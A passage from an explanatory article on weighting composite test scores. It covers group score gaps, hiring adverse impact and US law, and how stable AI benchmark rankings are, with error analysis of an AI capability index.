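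AppWorld, which tests agents on operating apps, needed only 15% of its tasks to meet the targets, and the tool-use benchmark tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, needed 90%, and 95% was not enough for the related SWE-bench Lite. A single task can decide which of two close agents is ahead, and SWE-bench Lite met the targets with a smaller share of its tasks when the test was whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points. These percentages are for predicting results on the full benchmark, so they do not account for error from the choice of tasks in that benchmark.

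Huang also warns against running the cheapest tasks first, because they may reveal little about the difference between two agents. The allocation rule can justify adding more questions to a cheap component, but it assumes that the questions within each component are a fair sample of their kind. An evaluator who picks only the cheap questions changes what the component measures.

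## What reweighting does to differences between groups

Changing the weights in a composite can change the gap between two groups' scores, as well as the composite's reliability. If men outscore women by more on an exam's multiple-choice section than on its essays, moving weight to multiple choice widens the gap on the composite. Testers usually express such a gap as a standardised group difference, *d*, the difference between the groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If *d* is 0.5 and scores follow a normal distribution, about 69% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average.

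### The gap on a composite

Suppose the builder has standardised the components, so that each has a standard deviation of 1 within the groups. The gap on the composite follows in three steps:

1. A gap of *d* on one component moves the groups' composite means apart by *w* × *d*, and these amounts add up.
2. The composite's standard deviation within the groups is the square root of its variance, which comes from the same formula as before, with the correlations measured within the groups.
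3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the standardised gap.

composite gap = Σ (*w* × *d*) ÷ standard deviation of the composite within groups

Gaps in opposite directions partly or completely cancel in a composite. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) reports results for the state's exams by sex. The seventh-grade means and standard deviations imply that girls lead by 0.28 standard deviations in English and boys lead by 0.11 in mathematics. Rhode Island reports the subjects separately, but if someone standardised and combined the scores, girls would lead with equal weights, the gap would vanish with about 72% of the weight on mathematics, and boys would lead with 80%.

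When all the component gaps favor the same group and all the weights are positive, the composite's gap is usually larger than the weighted average of the component gaps, and never smaller. If two equally weighted components each have a gap of 0.50 and correlate at 0.5, the gap on their sum is 1.00 ÷ √3, or 0.58. With ten such components it is 0.67. The gap grows because the differences between group means add up in full, while differences between individuals within a group partly cancel, since someone who is strong on one component is often weaker on another.

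Adding a second test may therefore reduce a gap less than employers hope. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, credit Sackett and Ellingson (1997) with working out implications of this kind for hiring. The 2007 paper uses published averages in which the gap between White and Black applicants is 1.00 on cognitive ability tests and 0.23 on structured interviews, where every applicant gets the same questions. An equally weighted composite has a gap of 0.78, which is larger than the 0.62 average of the two gaps because the two scores correlate at only 0.24.

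In a 1996 study by Pulakos and Schmitt, a verbal ability test had a gap between groups of 1.03. Combining it with three other measures reduced the gap to 0.63, and the other three alone had a gap of 0.23.

### Measurement error hides part of a gap

Error averages out to zero in both groups, so it does not change the difference between their means. It does increase the spread of scores within each group, and the standardised gap has that spread in its denominator. The result is:

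observed gap = true gap × √(reliability within groups)

If the true gap is 0.50 standard deviations, the observed gap on a test with a reliability of 0.70 is 0.42. Doubling the test's length raises its reliability to 0.82 and the observed gap to 0.45, although nobody's true score has changed. A small observed gap may therefore mean only that the test is noisy. The gap in raw percentage points would stay the same because it isn't divided by a standard deviation.

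The formula needs the reliability within groups, which can be well below the figure for everybody together. Rhode Island's seventh-grade mathematics exam, with a maximum of 54 points, is an example:

| Group | Students | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 9,560 | 20.2 | 11.69 | 3.19 | 0.93 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 5,436 | 16.1 | 9.18 | 3.03 | 0.89 |
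| Special education | 1,616 | 11.7 | 6.65 | 2.77 | 0.83 |
| English learners | 1,163 | 11.9 | 6.22 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

English learners have a smaller standard error than students as a whole but the lowest reliability in the table, because their scores vary only about half as much. If their standard deviation were 11.69 and their standard error stayed at 2.79 points, the reliability would be 0.94.

The exam is still not equally good for everyone. English learners averaged fewer than 12 points out of 54, so many questions were probably too hard to distinguish between them. A small standard error near the bottom of a scale arises partly because scores there have little room to vary. Easier questions would probably help these students more than reweighting would.

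Alphas for small groups can also be unreliable. In the Rhode Island results, the two highest alphas across all grades and both subjects, both 0.95, came from groups of 12 and 13 students.

### Men and women on AP exams

Several studies had found that women did better, relative to men, on written answers than on multiple choice. Mazzeo, Schmitt and Bleistein (1993), in *Sex-Related Performance Differences on Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Sections of Advanced Placement Examinations*, looked for the reasons. They ran three studies for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), using the AP exams in US History, Biology, Chemistry, and English Language and Composition.

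The first study tested whether reliability could explain the smaller gap on written sections. These sections usually contain more error, so they would show a smaller gap even if the true gaps were identical. The formula suggests that this effect is modest. With reliabilities of 0.93 for multiple choice and 0.70 for essays, a gap of 0.40 on the first would appear as 0.35 on the second. For it to shrink to 0.10, the essays would need a reliability of about 0.06. Mazzeo and colleagues found little support for this explanation. On every exam and in every ethnic group, substantial differences between men and women remained after they allowed for reliability.

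The second study looked for multiple-choice questions on which men did better than women with the same overall performance. Few had a large effect, and removing them hardly reduced the gap. The third study compared different kinds of written question. Women did relatively better on some questions than on others, and the pattern was fairly consistent across ethnic groups, but a question's topic seemed to matter more than its type.

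Biased marking is another possible explanation, since a marker might reward neat or fluent writing. *A Study of Gender and Performance on Advanced Placement History Examinations* (1991), another ETS report, found evidence against this. There was no difference between the sexes when markers scored the written answers for historical content. The regular marking, in which different readers judged each answer as a whole, had produced the same result.

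The pattern also appears in state exams for younger students. Sean Reardon and colleagues compared fourth- and eighth-grade tests across US states and found that boys did better relative to girls on tests with a larger share of multiple-choice questions, according to the American Educational Research Association's *How Test Format May Influence Gender Achievement Gaps on State Standardized Tests* (2018). The Journalist's Resource reports that format explained about 25% of the state-to-state variation in gender gaps. The scores were from 2008–09, and many states have changed their tests since.

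By contrast, a Michigan study, *Gender differences in mathematics and science on a high school proficiency exam* (1998), found that across students of all abilities, question format had only a small effect on the differences between the sexes in science and none in mathematics. Among the strongest students, however, men did relatively better on multiple choice and women on written answers. This may be why the effect appears among AP students, who are mostly strong students. In its report on a large ETS review, Education Week (1997) says that controlled studies of open-ended and multiple-choice questions found no effect of format on the differences between the sexes.

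These findings may differ because the format itself matters less than what examiners ask in each format. An essay on the causes of a war calls for different skills from 70 factual questions, and a controlled comparison removes much of that difference. For someone choosing weights, the gap is the same size whether it comes from the format or the questions, but its source matters for deciding whether it reflects something the exam ought to measure.

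### From gaps to pass rates

The multiple-choice and essay example used earlier for choosing weights can show how much reweighting matters. Suppose the gap between two groups is 0.40 on multiple choice and 0.10 on the essays, and that the reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.70 and the correlation of 0.72 hold within each group. These gaps are invented. The calculation for two sets of weights is:

- With equal weights, the gap is (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.10) ÷ √0.86 = 0.27.
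- With 75% of the weight on multiple choice, it is (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10) ÷ √0.895 = 0.34.

About a tenth of this increase comes from the improvement in reliability. The rest comes from measuring more of what the multiple-choice section tests.

We can convert the gaps into pass rates by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and that the pass mark is set so that 60% of the higher-scoring group pass. With equal weights, 49.4% of the other group pass. With 75% of the weight on multiple choice, 46.4% pass, which is about 30 fewer people per thousand in that group.

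| Weight on multiple choice | Reliability | Correlation with the equal-weight target | Gap | Pass rate of the lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.807 | 0.891 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.27 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.34 | 46% |
| 85% | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.37 | 45% |
| 100% | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.40 | 44% |

The same gap has a larger proportional effect when fewer people pass. If only 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, 6.0% of the lower-scoring group pass with equal weights and 5.2% pass with 75% of the weight on multiple choice. The lower-scoring group's pass rate therefore falls from 60% to 52% of the higher-scoring group's, compared with a fall from 82% to 77% at the easier pass mark. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2010), in *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off*, give tables for this conversion at many gaps and selection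 rates.

The table also shows that raising the multiple-choice weight from 85% to 100% widens the gap, lowers reliability and takes the score further from its target. Between 50% and 73%, the builder must choose between a better match with the target and a narrower gap.

### Trade-off curves in hiring

De Corte, Lievens and Sackett developed a method for showing the trade-off between predicting job performance and reducing the gap in hiring rates between groups. Employers know how to find the weights that best predict performance, but they had mostly relied on trial and error to find weights that do nearly as well with a smaller gap. The method searches for Pareto-optimal weights, meaning that no other weights would improve one goal without making the other worse. Plotting the results gives a trade-off curve.

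The worked example has four measures: a cognitive ability test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness scale, and a biodata questionnaire about the applicant's background and experience. A quarter of the applicants are Black, the rest are White, and the employer hires 15% of all applicants. The first column below is the average job performance of those hired, in standard deviations. The second is the adverse impact ratio, which is the hiring rate of Black applicants divided by that of White applicants.

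| Performance of those hired | Adverse impact ratio | Cognitive ability | Interview | Conscientiousness | Biodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

Changing the weights so that performance falls by 5%, from 0.78 to 0.74, raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.48. By the composite-gap formula, the new weights reduce the gap from 0.70 to 0.45. With 1,000 applicants and 150 jobs, the number of Black applicants hired would rise from about 14 to about 21. But raising the ratio to 0.80 would reduce the performance figure by 40% and leave an employer choosing people mainly by a conscientiousness scale.

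Careless weighting can also lower performance substantially. At a ratio of 0.48, the best weights give a performance of 0.74 and the worst give 0.52. An employer that has not looked for the best weights may be able to improve on both goals at once.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a hiring ratio below 0.80 is initial evidence of discrimination. Schmitt, Rogers and colleagues (1997), in *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations*, found that adding measures with small gaps to an ability test with a large one substantially reduced the composite's gap, but most combinations still failed the rule.

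The curve depends on estimates of the gaps, correlations and predictive power of each measure. De Corte and colleagues tested how much errors in these estimates matter by varying each one at random by up to 50% in either direction. They compared the optimal weights with weights that did worse on both goals under the original estimates. Under the varied estimates, the optimal weights still did better on both goals in 61% to 70% of comparisons, and worse on both in at most 3%.

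A harder test is to estimate the weights from one sample of people and apply them to new ones. The best weights for the first sample partly reflect chance patterns that will not recur. Song, Wee and Newman (2017) simulated this in *Diversity shrinkage*. For a mix of cognitive and other measures, like the one in the example, a sizeable part of the expected gain in diversity disappeared with samples of 500 or fewer. For composites made only of cognitive subtests, the loss was typically negligible with at least 100 people. The loss was larger when the expected gain was larger.

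Even so, with samples of at least 100, the optimised weights typically did better than equal weights in new samples. An employer with a few hundred past hires can therefore expect some benefit from the method, but should not take the numbers on the curve as a forecast.

### Should builders choose weights to narrow gaps?

Choosing weights to narrow a gap between groups is easiest to justify when the choice has little effect on anything else. In He's two-test example, a wide range of weights gave almost the same reliability. If weights at one end of such a range produce a smaller gap, the builder loses very little reliability by using them. Keeping the existing weights is also a choice, and often nobody has justified them.

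A second argument is that a test can exaggerate the difference between groups in job performance. In the averages that De Corte and colleagues use, the gap between White and Black workers is 1.00 on cognitive ability tests but only 0.21 on job task performance. Error in measuring performance could explain only a small part of that contrast. Even if the performance measure had a reliability of 0.50, a gap of 0.21 would correspond to a true gap of only 0.30.

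The main argument against choosing weights for their effect on the gap between groups is that the score may no longer mean what its users expect. A gap can also result from unequal schooling, in which case reweighting makes the scores look more equal without anyone having learned more.

There is also the technical objection that a builder who looks only at the observed gap has an incentive to include bad tests, because error narrows that gap. In the multiple-choice and essay example, equal weights give a gap of 0.27. Replacing the essays with random numbers would give a gap of 0.28, almost as narrow, but would cut the composite's reliability from 0.89 to 0.47.

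For these reasons, it is better to set the target composite first and then compare gaps among the weights that match it about equally well. Outside evidence can help set the target. In *Sex Differences in the Relationship of Advanced Placement Essay and Multiple-Choice Scores*, for example, Bridgeman and Lewis (1991) matched scores on four AP exams with students' first-year grades at 32 colleges. If essay scores predict later work in a subject as well as multiple-choice scores do, a college has a reason to value them that does not depend on the size of the gap.

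US employment law limits how an employer can reduce the gap between groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. De Corte and colleagues argue that their method complies because it applies the same weights and cut-off to every applicant. Whether an employer may consider race when choosing those weights is more contentious. Rupp, Song and Strah (2020), in *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off*, describe possible court challenges to the method and offer defences against each.

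The law has also given employers a reason to look for such weights. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages one group without adequate justification, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. De Corte and colleagues say the legal question in the US is whether an alternative exists with "substantially equal validity" and less adverse impact, and they count different weights as an alternative. They consider it a value judgement how much validity an employer can lose before it is no longer substantially equal.

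The federal government has since turned against this approach. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had interpreted the law unconstitutionally, including in its 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

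National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that the opinion would require plaintiffs to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Weights that improved performance and narrowed the gap would still meet that standard, but weights that reduced performance by 5% might not, however much they narrowed the gap.

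The opinion is the executive branch's legal position, and courts may disagree with it. In October 2026 the EEOC submitted a final rule to the White House for review. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the agency's guidelines, with a planned effective date of January 2027. Liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII, so the withdrawal alone would not protect employers from lawsuits over how they weight their tests.

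## Checking whether a ranking survives other weights

A composite can be highly reliable and still rank test-takers differently when the weights change. Suppose three standardised components are uncorrelated and each has a reliability of 0.95. One composite weights them equally, and another gives the first 60% and the other two 20% each. Both have a reliability of 0.95, so either would correlate at 0.95 with a repeat of itself on new questions, but they correlate at only 0.87 with each other. Longer tests would barely help, because even the composites' true scores correlate at 0.87.

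### The correlation between two weightings

For two sets of weights on the same components, *w* and *v*, the formula is:

correlation = *w*′*Cv* ÷ √(*w*′*Cw* × *v*′*Cv*)

*C* is again the matrix of the components' variances and covariances. The numerator is the covariance of the two composites, and the terms under the root are their variances. For the three uncorrelated components, the calculation is:

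- The covariance is ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.33.
- The variance with equal weights is 3 × ⅓² = 0.33.
- The variance with unequal weights is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.
- The correlation is 0.33 ÷ √(0.33 × 0.44) = 0.87.

If the components correlate at 0.7 with each other, the first three figures become 0.80, 0.80 and 0.83, and the two composites correlate at 0.98. If the components correlate at −0.3, those three figures become 0.13, 0.13 and 0.27, and the correlation between the composites falls to 0.70.

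If scores are normally distributed, we can convert these correlations into the chance that two test-takers change order. The last two columns show this chance for test-takers who are 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations apart on the equally weighted composite.

| Correlation between components | Correlation between composites | Any two test-takers change order | 0.1 SD apart | 0.5 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
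| 0.7 | 0.98 | 6% | 36% | 4% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 16% | 45% | 27% |
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 25% | 47% | 36% |

Even when composites built with two sets of weights correlate at 0.98, two test-takers with close scores change order more than a third of the time. Among test-takers with the same average, anyone who is stronger on one component must be weaker on another. If three components correlate at 0.7 in the whole population, they correlate at −0.5 among test-takers whose averages are equal. A buyer comparing the top three models therefore can't rely much on a high correlation across the whole league table.

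### When the weights hardly matter

Wang and Stanley concluded in 1970 that even random weights give almost the same composite when there are many positively correlated components. This follows from the formula. If every pair of components correlates at 0.5, two composites with weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 typically correlate at about 0.95 with five components and 0.98 with 20. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between the composites stays near 0.75 however many components there are.

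Exam sections usually do overlap. Powers and Brennan's estimates for AP Biology imply that a composite with 60% of its points from multiple choice would correlate at about 0.99 with one with 40%. If each version passed half the students, about 4% would pass one and fail the other. Modu (1981) examined rankings for the AP programme in *Effects of Different Methods of Weighting Subscores on the Composite-score Ranking*. A Turkish thesis, *Alt testlerin farklı şekilde ağırlıklandırılmasının birey sıralaması açısından incelenmesi üzerine bir çalışma*, compared rankings under different subtest weights and found quite high rank correlations.

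AI benchmarks overlap a good deal too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers dozens of benchmarks for AI agents, reports that a single underlying dimension accounts for 67.1% of the variance in benchmark scores, though this figure is rough because the data include only 16 systems. If it is about right, moderate changes in the weights of a broad index should leave its overall order mostly intact. In the same analysis, a single dimension accounts for only 32.0% of the variance in scores on individual tasks, so a ranking based on a handful of tasks would depend much more on their weights.

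Weights also matter much more when an index combines competing qualities, such as accuracy and speed.

### How to check a ranking

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and recommends testing how far the results depend on them. Its list of things to vary also includes the choice of indicators, errors in the data, the method of rescaling and the type of average. For a composite of tests, the procedure could be:

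1. Decide which weights a reasonable person could defend, before looking at the rankings they produce. One method in the handbook is to give each expert a budget of points to divide among the components, which works for up to 10 or 12 of them.
2. Draw several thousand sets of weights from that range, recalculate the composite each time and record everybody's rank.
3. Go back to the original weights and redraw the questions in each component at random, with replacement. Every test-taker should get the same redrawn questions.
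4. Leave out one component at a time.
5. Report the range of ranks for each test-taker, and how often each close pair changes order.

Running the steps separately shows which choice matters most. The handbook calls this sensitivity analysis and distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which gives the total range.

A small invented example shows what each check can reveal:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
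|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 60% | 62% | 62% | 61.3% |
| Model C | 52% | 58% | 58% | 56.0% |

B leads with equal weights, but A overtakes it once benchmark 1 has more than 37.5% of the weight. If the weight on benchmark 1 is drawn uniformly from 20% to 60%, A comes first in 56% of draws, second in 38% and last in 6%. A comes last if benchmark 1 is left out and first if either of the other benchmarks is. Calling B the best of the three therefore requires a reason for giving benchmark 1 only a third of the weight.

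B ranks first or second in this test, and C ranks second or third. These ranges overlap even though B beats C on all three benchmarks and therefore ranks above it under any positive weights. For this reason, it helps to report comparisons between pairs of models as well as ranges. Comparing two models requires no simulation, because the gap between their composite scores is a weighted sum of their gaps on the components, and the builder can solve for any weights at which they tie.

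The ranking could also change with different questions. If each benchmark has 100 questions, the models' errors are independent, and the table shows their true scores, then with equal weights a new set of questions would put A ahead of B about 37% of the time and C ahead of B about 9% of the time. No reweighting of the present scores could put C ahead of B. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, which would make both reversals less likely.

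The procedure's weak point is its first step, choosing the range of weights, because almost any ranking will look fragile if the range is wide enough and solid if it is narrow enough. The handbook also warns that a robust index can still rest on a poor idea. It found in 2008 that very few studies mentioned the uncertainty in building a composite. The OECD has since used simulations of this kind to test whether the scores in its Fiscal Advocacy Index remain similar under other weights.

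### Diverse benchmarks give less stable rankings

The earlier calculation implies that the more the components of an index disagree, the more its ranking depends on the weights. Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this on real AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They used social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and treated tasks as voters and models as candidates.

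For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. In expectation, this keeps the order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them. If a share α of the answers stays intact, every gap is multiplied by α, which affects the overall ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by α. They then searched for the combination of shares that changed the overall ranking most. They measured diversity by how much the order of the models differed between tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

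The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96. In the worst case, 12% of pairs changed order on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% changed order on the OpenLLM leaderboard, which has six dissimilar tasks and a diversity of 0.82.

Those are worst cases, and the search could cut a task's weight to 1% or less of its original value, which few people would defend. A milder search that kept at least half of each task's weight still reversed 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM and moved one model by 45% of the length of the table. The analysis covered only the top 100 of several thousand models, so many of the scores were probably close together.

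An index that covers different skills ought to give different rankings to users with different priorities. Zhang and Hardt present the trade-off between diversity and stability as a limitation of benchmarks with many tasks, but dropping the dissimilar tasks to make the ranking stable would hide the disagreement. It is better to keep them and state whose priorities the weights represent.

They also studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by their win rate, or how often a model beats another on a task. Adding a weaker model to such a benchmark can change the order of the others, which is a third problem. In one of their examples, two of three models tie with 10 wins each over nine tasks. When a fourth model is added, one of the tied models beats it on all nine tasks and the other on six. The tie becomes 19 wins to 16 (the paper misprints 16 as 17), although the original models' scores have not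 changed. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, adding suitably chosen models moved one of the top models by at least half the length of their ranking.

The research group has since turned its measures into a software package, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), that anyone can use to test a benchmark.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions under which such problems disappear. The title refers to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. Here the voters are measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length. When models were ordered by average rank on MMLU, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved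 Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

The problem disappears if the measures are "single-peaked". This means that the models can be arranged in one line, for example from fastest to most accurate, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are on either side of its top-ranked model. The builder can then compare models two at a time and place the one that does better on most measures higher. These comparisons never produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and adding a model cannot change the order of the others. The condition held in every subject for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. However, majority comparisons ignore the size of the gaps, so a tiny advantage in speed counts as much as a large one in accuracy.

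### Duplicated benchmarks

An index-maker can also change the weights unintentionally by including the same thing more than once. If someone adds four copies of one benchmark to an equally weighted index of ten, that benchmark's share of the nominal weight rises from 10% to 36%. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, but cautions against treating every high correlation as a sign of it. In one index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The handbook leaves open whether these are one aspect of innovation or two, because the answer depends on what the index is meant to capture.

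Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested a way to control duplicates automatically. They collected 5,371 scores that AI developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the possible scores were present, since most developers report only some benchmarks. A plain average would favor models whose developers reported easy benchmarks. Lin and Lin therefore fitted a curve to each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of ability, much as item response models do for single questions. They estimated each model's ability from its reported scores.

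The weights come from short descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists, *d*, shows how different the descriptions are. The rest of the calculation is:

similarity = e^(−*d*² ÷ (2 × *h*²))

weight = 1 ÷ (sum of the benchmark's similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself)

A benchmark unlike any other has a similarity sum of 1 and keeps its full weight. Five identical benchmarks each have a sum of 5 and a weight of one fifth, so together they count once. Lin and Lin set *h* to a quarter of the median distance, so two benchmarks at the median distance have a similarity of only 0.0003. The rule therefore reduces the weight of near-duplicates but doesn't correct broader imbalances between topics.

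The test added four exact copies of each of eight benchmarks in turn, recalculating the ranking each time. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with similarity weights. They moved by 5.9 places on average when the ranking used a simple average of standardised scores, without the fitted curves. Some models moved much further, with one moving 73 places under equal weights and another moving 44 under similarity weights. Small changes in estimated ability can cause such large moves when models are close together. In a separate set of 605 configurations from Artificial Analysis, the median gap between neighbours was 0.004 standard deviations.

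Some movement remains with similarity weights because adding a copy also slightly lowers the weights of other benchmarks with related descriptions. When Lin and Lin marked the copies for the program and split the original weight among them from the start, no model moved. Index-makers should therefore merge the exact copies they can identify and use similarity weights for the doubtful cases.

The method can fail when models report different benchmarks. If an original and its four copies each have a weight of one fifth, a model with scores on all five gets the full weight for that skill. A model with a score only on the original gets one fifth of it, so its other results count for too much. Lin and Lin measured the effect by giving the copies to only some of the models that had reported the original:

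| Share of those models that also had the copies | Average movement with equal weights (places) | With similarity weights (places) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

At 25%, similarity weights did more harm than good. Real data often look like the bottom row. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks, at most a quarter of the models scored on the benchmark were also scored on its closest neighbour.

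The repair is to calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it has scores. If a model has a score only on the original, the original gets full weight, and if it has scores on all five entries, each gets one fifth. At 25%, this reduced the average movement to 0.15 places and did better than equal weights in all 88 tests. It also worked on a natural case of duplication, where outside testers had measured 13 of the benchmarks again. Including their results raised those benchmarks' share of the weight from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weights, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under the repaired rule.

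Additional independent measurements of a skill can make a composite more reliable, even if the skill's total weight stays the same. In a simulation with eight equally weighted skills, Lin and Lin added four independent measurements of one skill and kept its total weight at one eighth. The composite's error variance fell by 10%, whereas adding exact copies left it unchanged.

More stable rankings were not noticeably better at predicting results on benchmarks that Lin and Lin had held back. The average rank correlation was 0.802 with similarity weights and 0.799 with equal weights, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all the benchmarks instead of a selected ten helped more, raising the correlation from 0.765 to 0.802. Descriptions are also an imperfect guide to redundancy. On a separate set of tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear relationship between how similar two tasks' descriptions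 were and whether the same models did unexpectedly well on both.

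## AI capability indices: where the error comes from

In an index of AI capability, most of the measurement error can come from benchmarks that supply very few of the questions. The Intelligence Index is a useful example because its publisher, Artificial Analysis, gives the length and weight of every component. Version 5.0.1, released in November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

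### Four short benchmarks

Scores run from 0 to 100, so a right-or-wrong question has a standard deviation of 50 points and a variance of 2,500 if a model solves half the questions of its kind. The question-sampling error that a component adds to the index, in squared index points, is then:

error variance = *w*² × 2,500 ÷ number of questions

| Evaluation | What models do | Questions | Runs of each | Weight | Error variance | Share of error variance |
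|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 1 | 15% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 657 | 1 | 5% | 0.010 | 0.4% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.063 | 2.7% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% | 0.426 | 18.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% | 0.379 | 16.1% |
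| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% | 0.804 | 34.2% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | 0.625 | 26.6% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | 0.019 | 0.8% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.025 | 1.1% |

The calculation excludes AA-Briefcase, which has an Elo rating instead of a percentage score. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. AA-Omniscience has two scores, for accuracy and for avoiding false answers, which the table treats as one.

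The variances add up to 2.35, so the standard error is about 1.5 index points and a 95% interval is about ±3 points. FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench evaluations and CritPt produce 95% of the error variance. They have half of the index's weight but only 308 of the 5,065 questions in the calculation, or 6%.

One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions. Adding 3,000 more factual questions would lower the standard error only from 1.533 to 1.530, while adding 70 more tasks to Terminal-Bench-Science would lower it to 1.40. If all questions cost the same, the allocation rule would divide the 5,065 questions in proportion to the weights, which would cut the standard error to 0.6. But long command-line tasks cost far more than factual questions.

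### What the calculation leaves out

Models rarely solve exactly half the questions, and the error is smaller when the success rate is further from 50%. Raschka (2026), a gallery of language-model designs, gives Mistral Large 4 these category scores: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. If the model's success rate on each evaluation equals its score for that category, the standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 at a 50% success rate.

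Running a model several times also reduces the error if its results vary from run to run. With the variances used earlier (0.15 between questions and 0.10 between runs), the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Rerun error alone accounts for about 0.5 points.

FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA give partial credit, which makes scores less variable than all-or-nothing marking with the same average. GDP.pdf, by contrast, gives credit for a task only if a model meets all of that task's criteria, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass only about a third of the tasks. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but an answer that misses one criterion gets the same score as one that misses ten.

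AA-Briefcase adds error that the table does not include. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. This score has a weight of 15%, so a difference of 100 Elo points changes the index by 0.75 points. The rating would need a standard error of about 105 Elo points to add as much error variance as CritPt.

The 91 AA-Briefcase tasks come from only four scenarios, however, and tasks within a scenario share files and context. A model that suits one scenario may do well on all of its tasks. If a benchmark has groups of *m* related tasks and the results within a group correlate at *r*, its error variance grows by this factor:

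1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With about 23 tasks per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.2, so the 91 tasks would give about as much information as 29 unrelated ones.

Grading is another source of error. One AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 30% of the index's weight. If it favours some models' answers, longer benchmarks will not remove that bias. Answer keys can also be wrong. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answers in AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents that had 100 questions. Those corrections could have moved a model's index score by up to 0.8 points at the 5% weight AA-LCR then had.

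Replacing the graders may have little effect on how models rank. When Artificial Analysis upgraded several of its graders in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. This is reassuring about those graders, though the old and new ones could share a bias.

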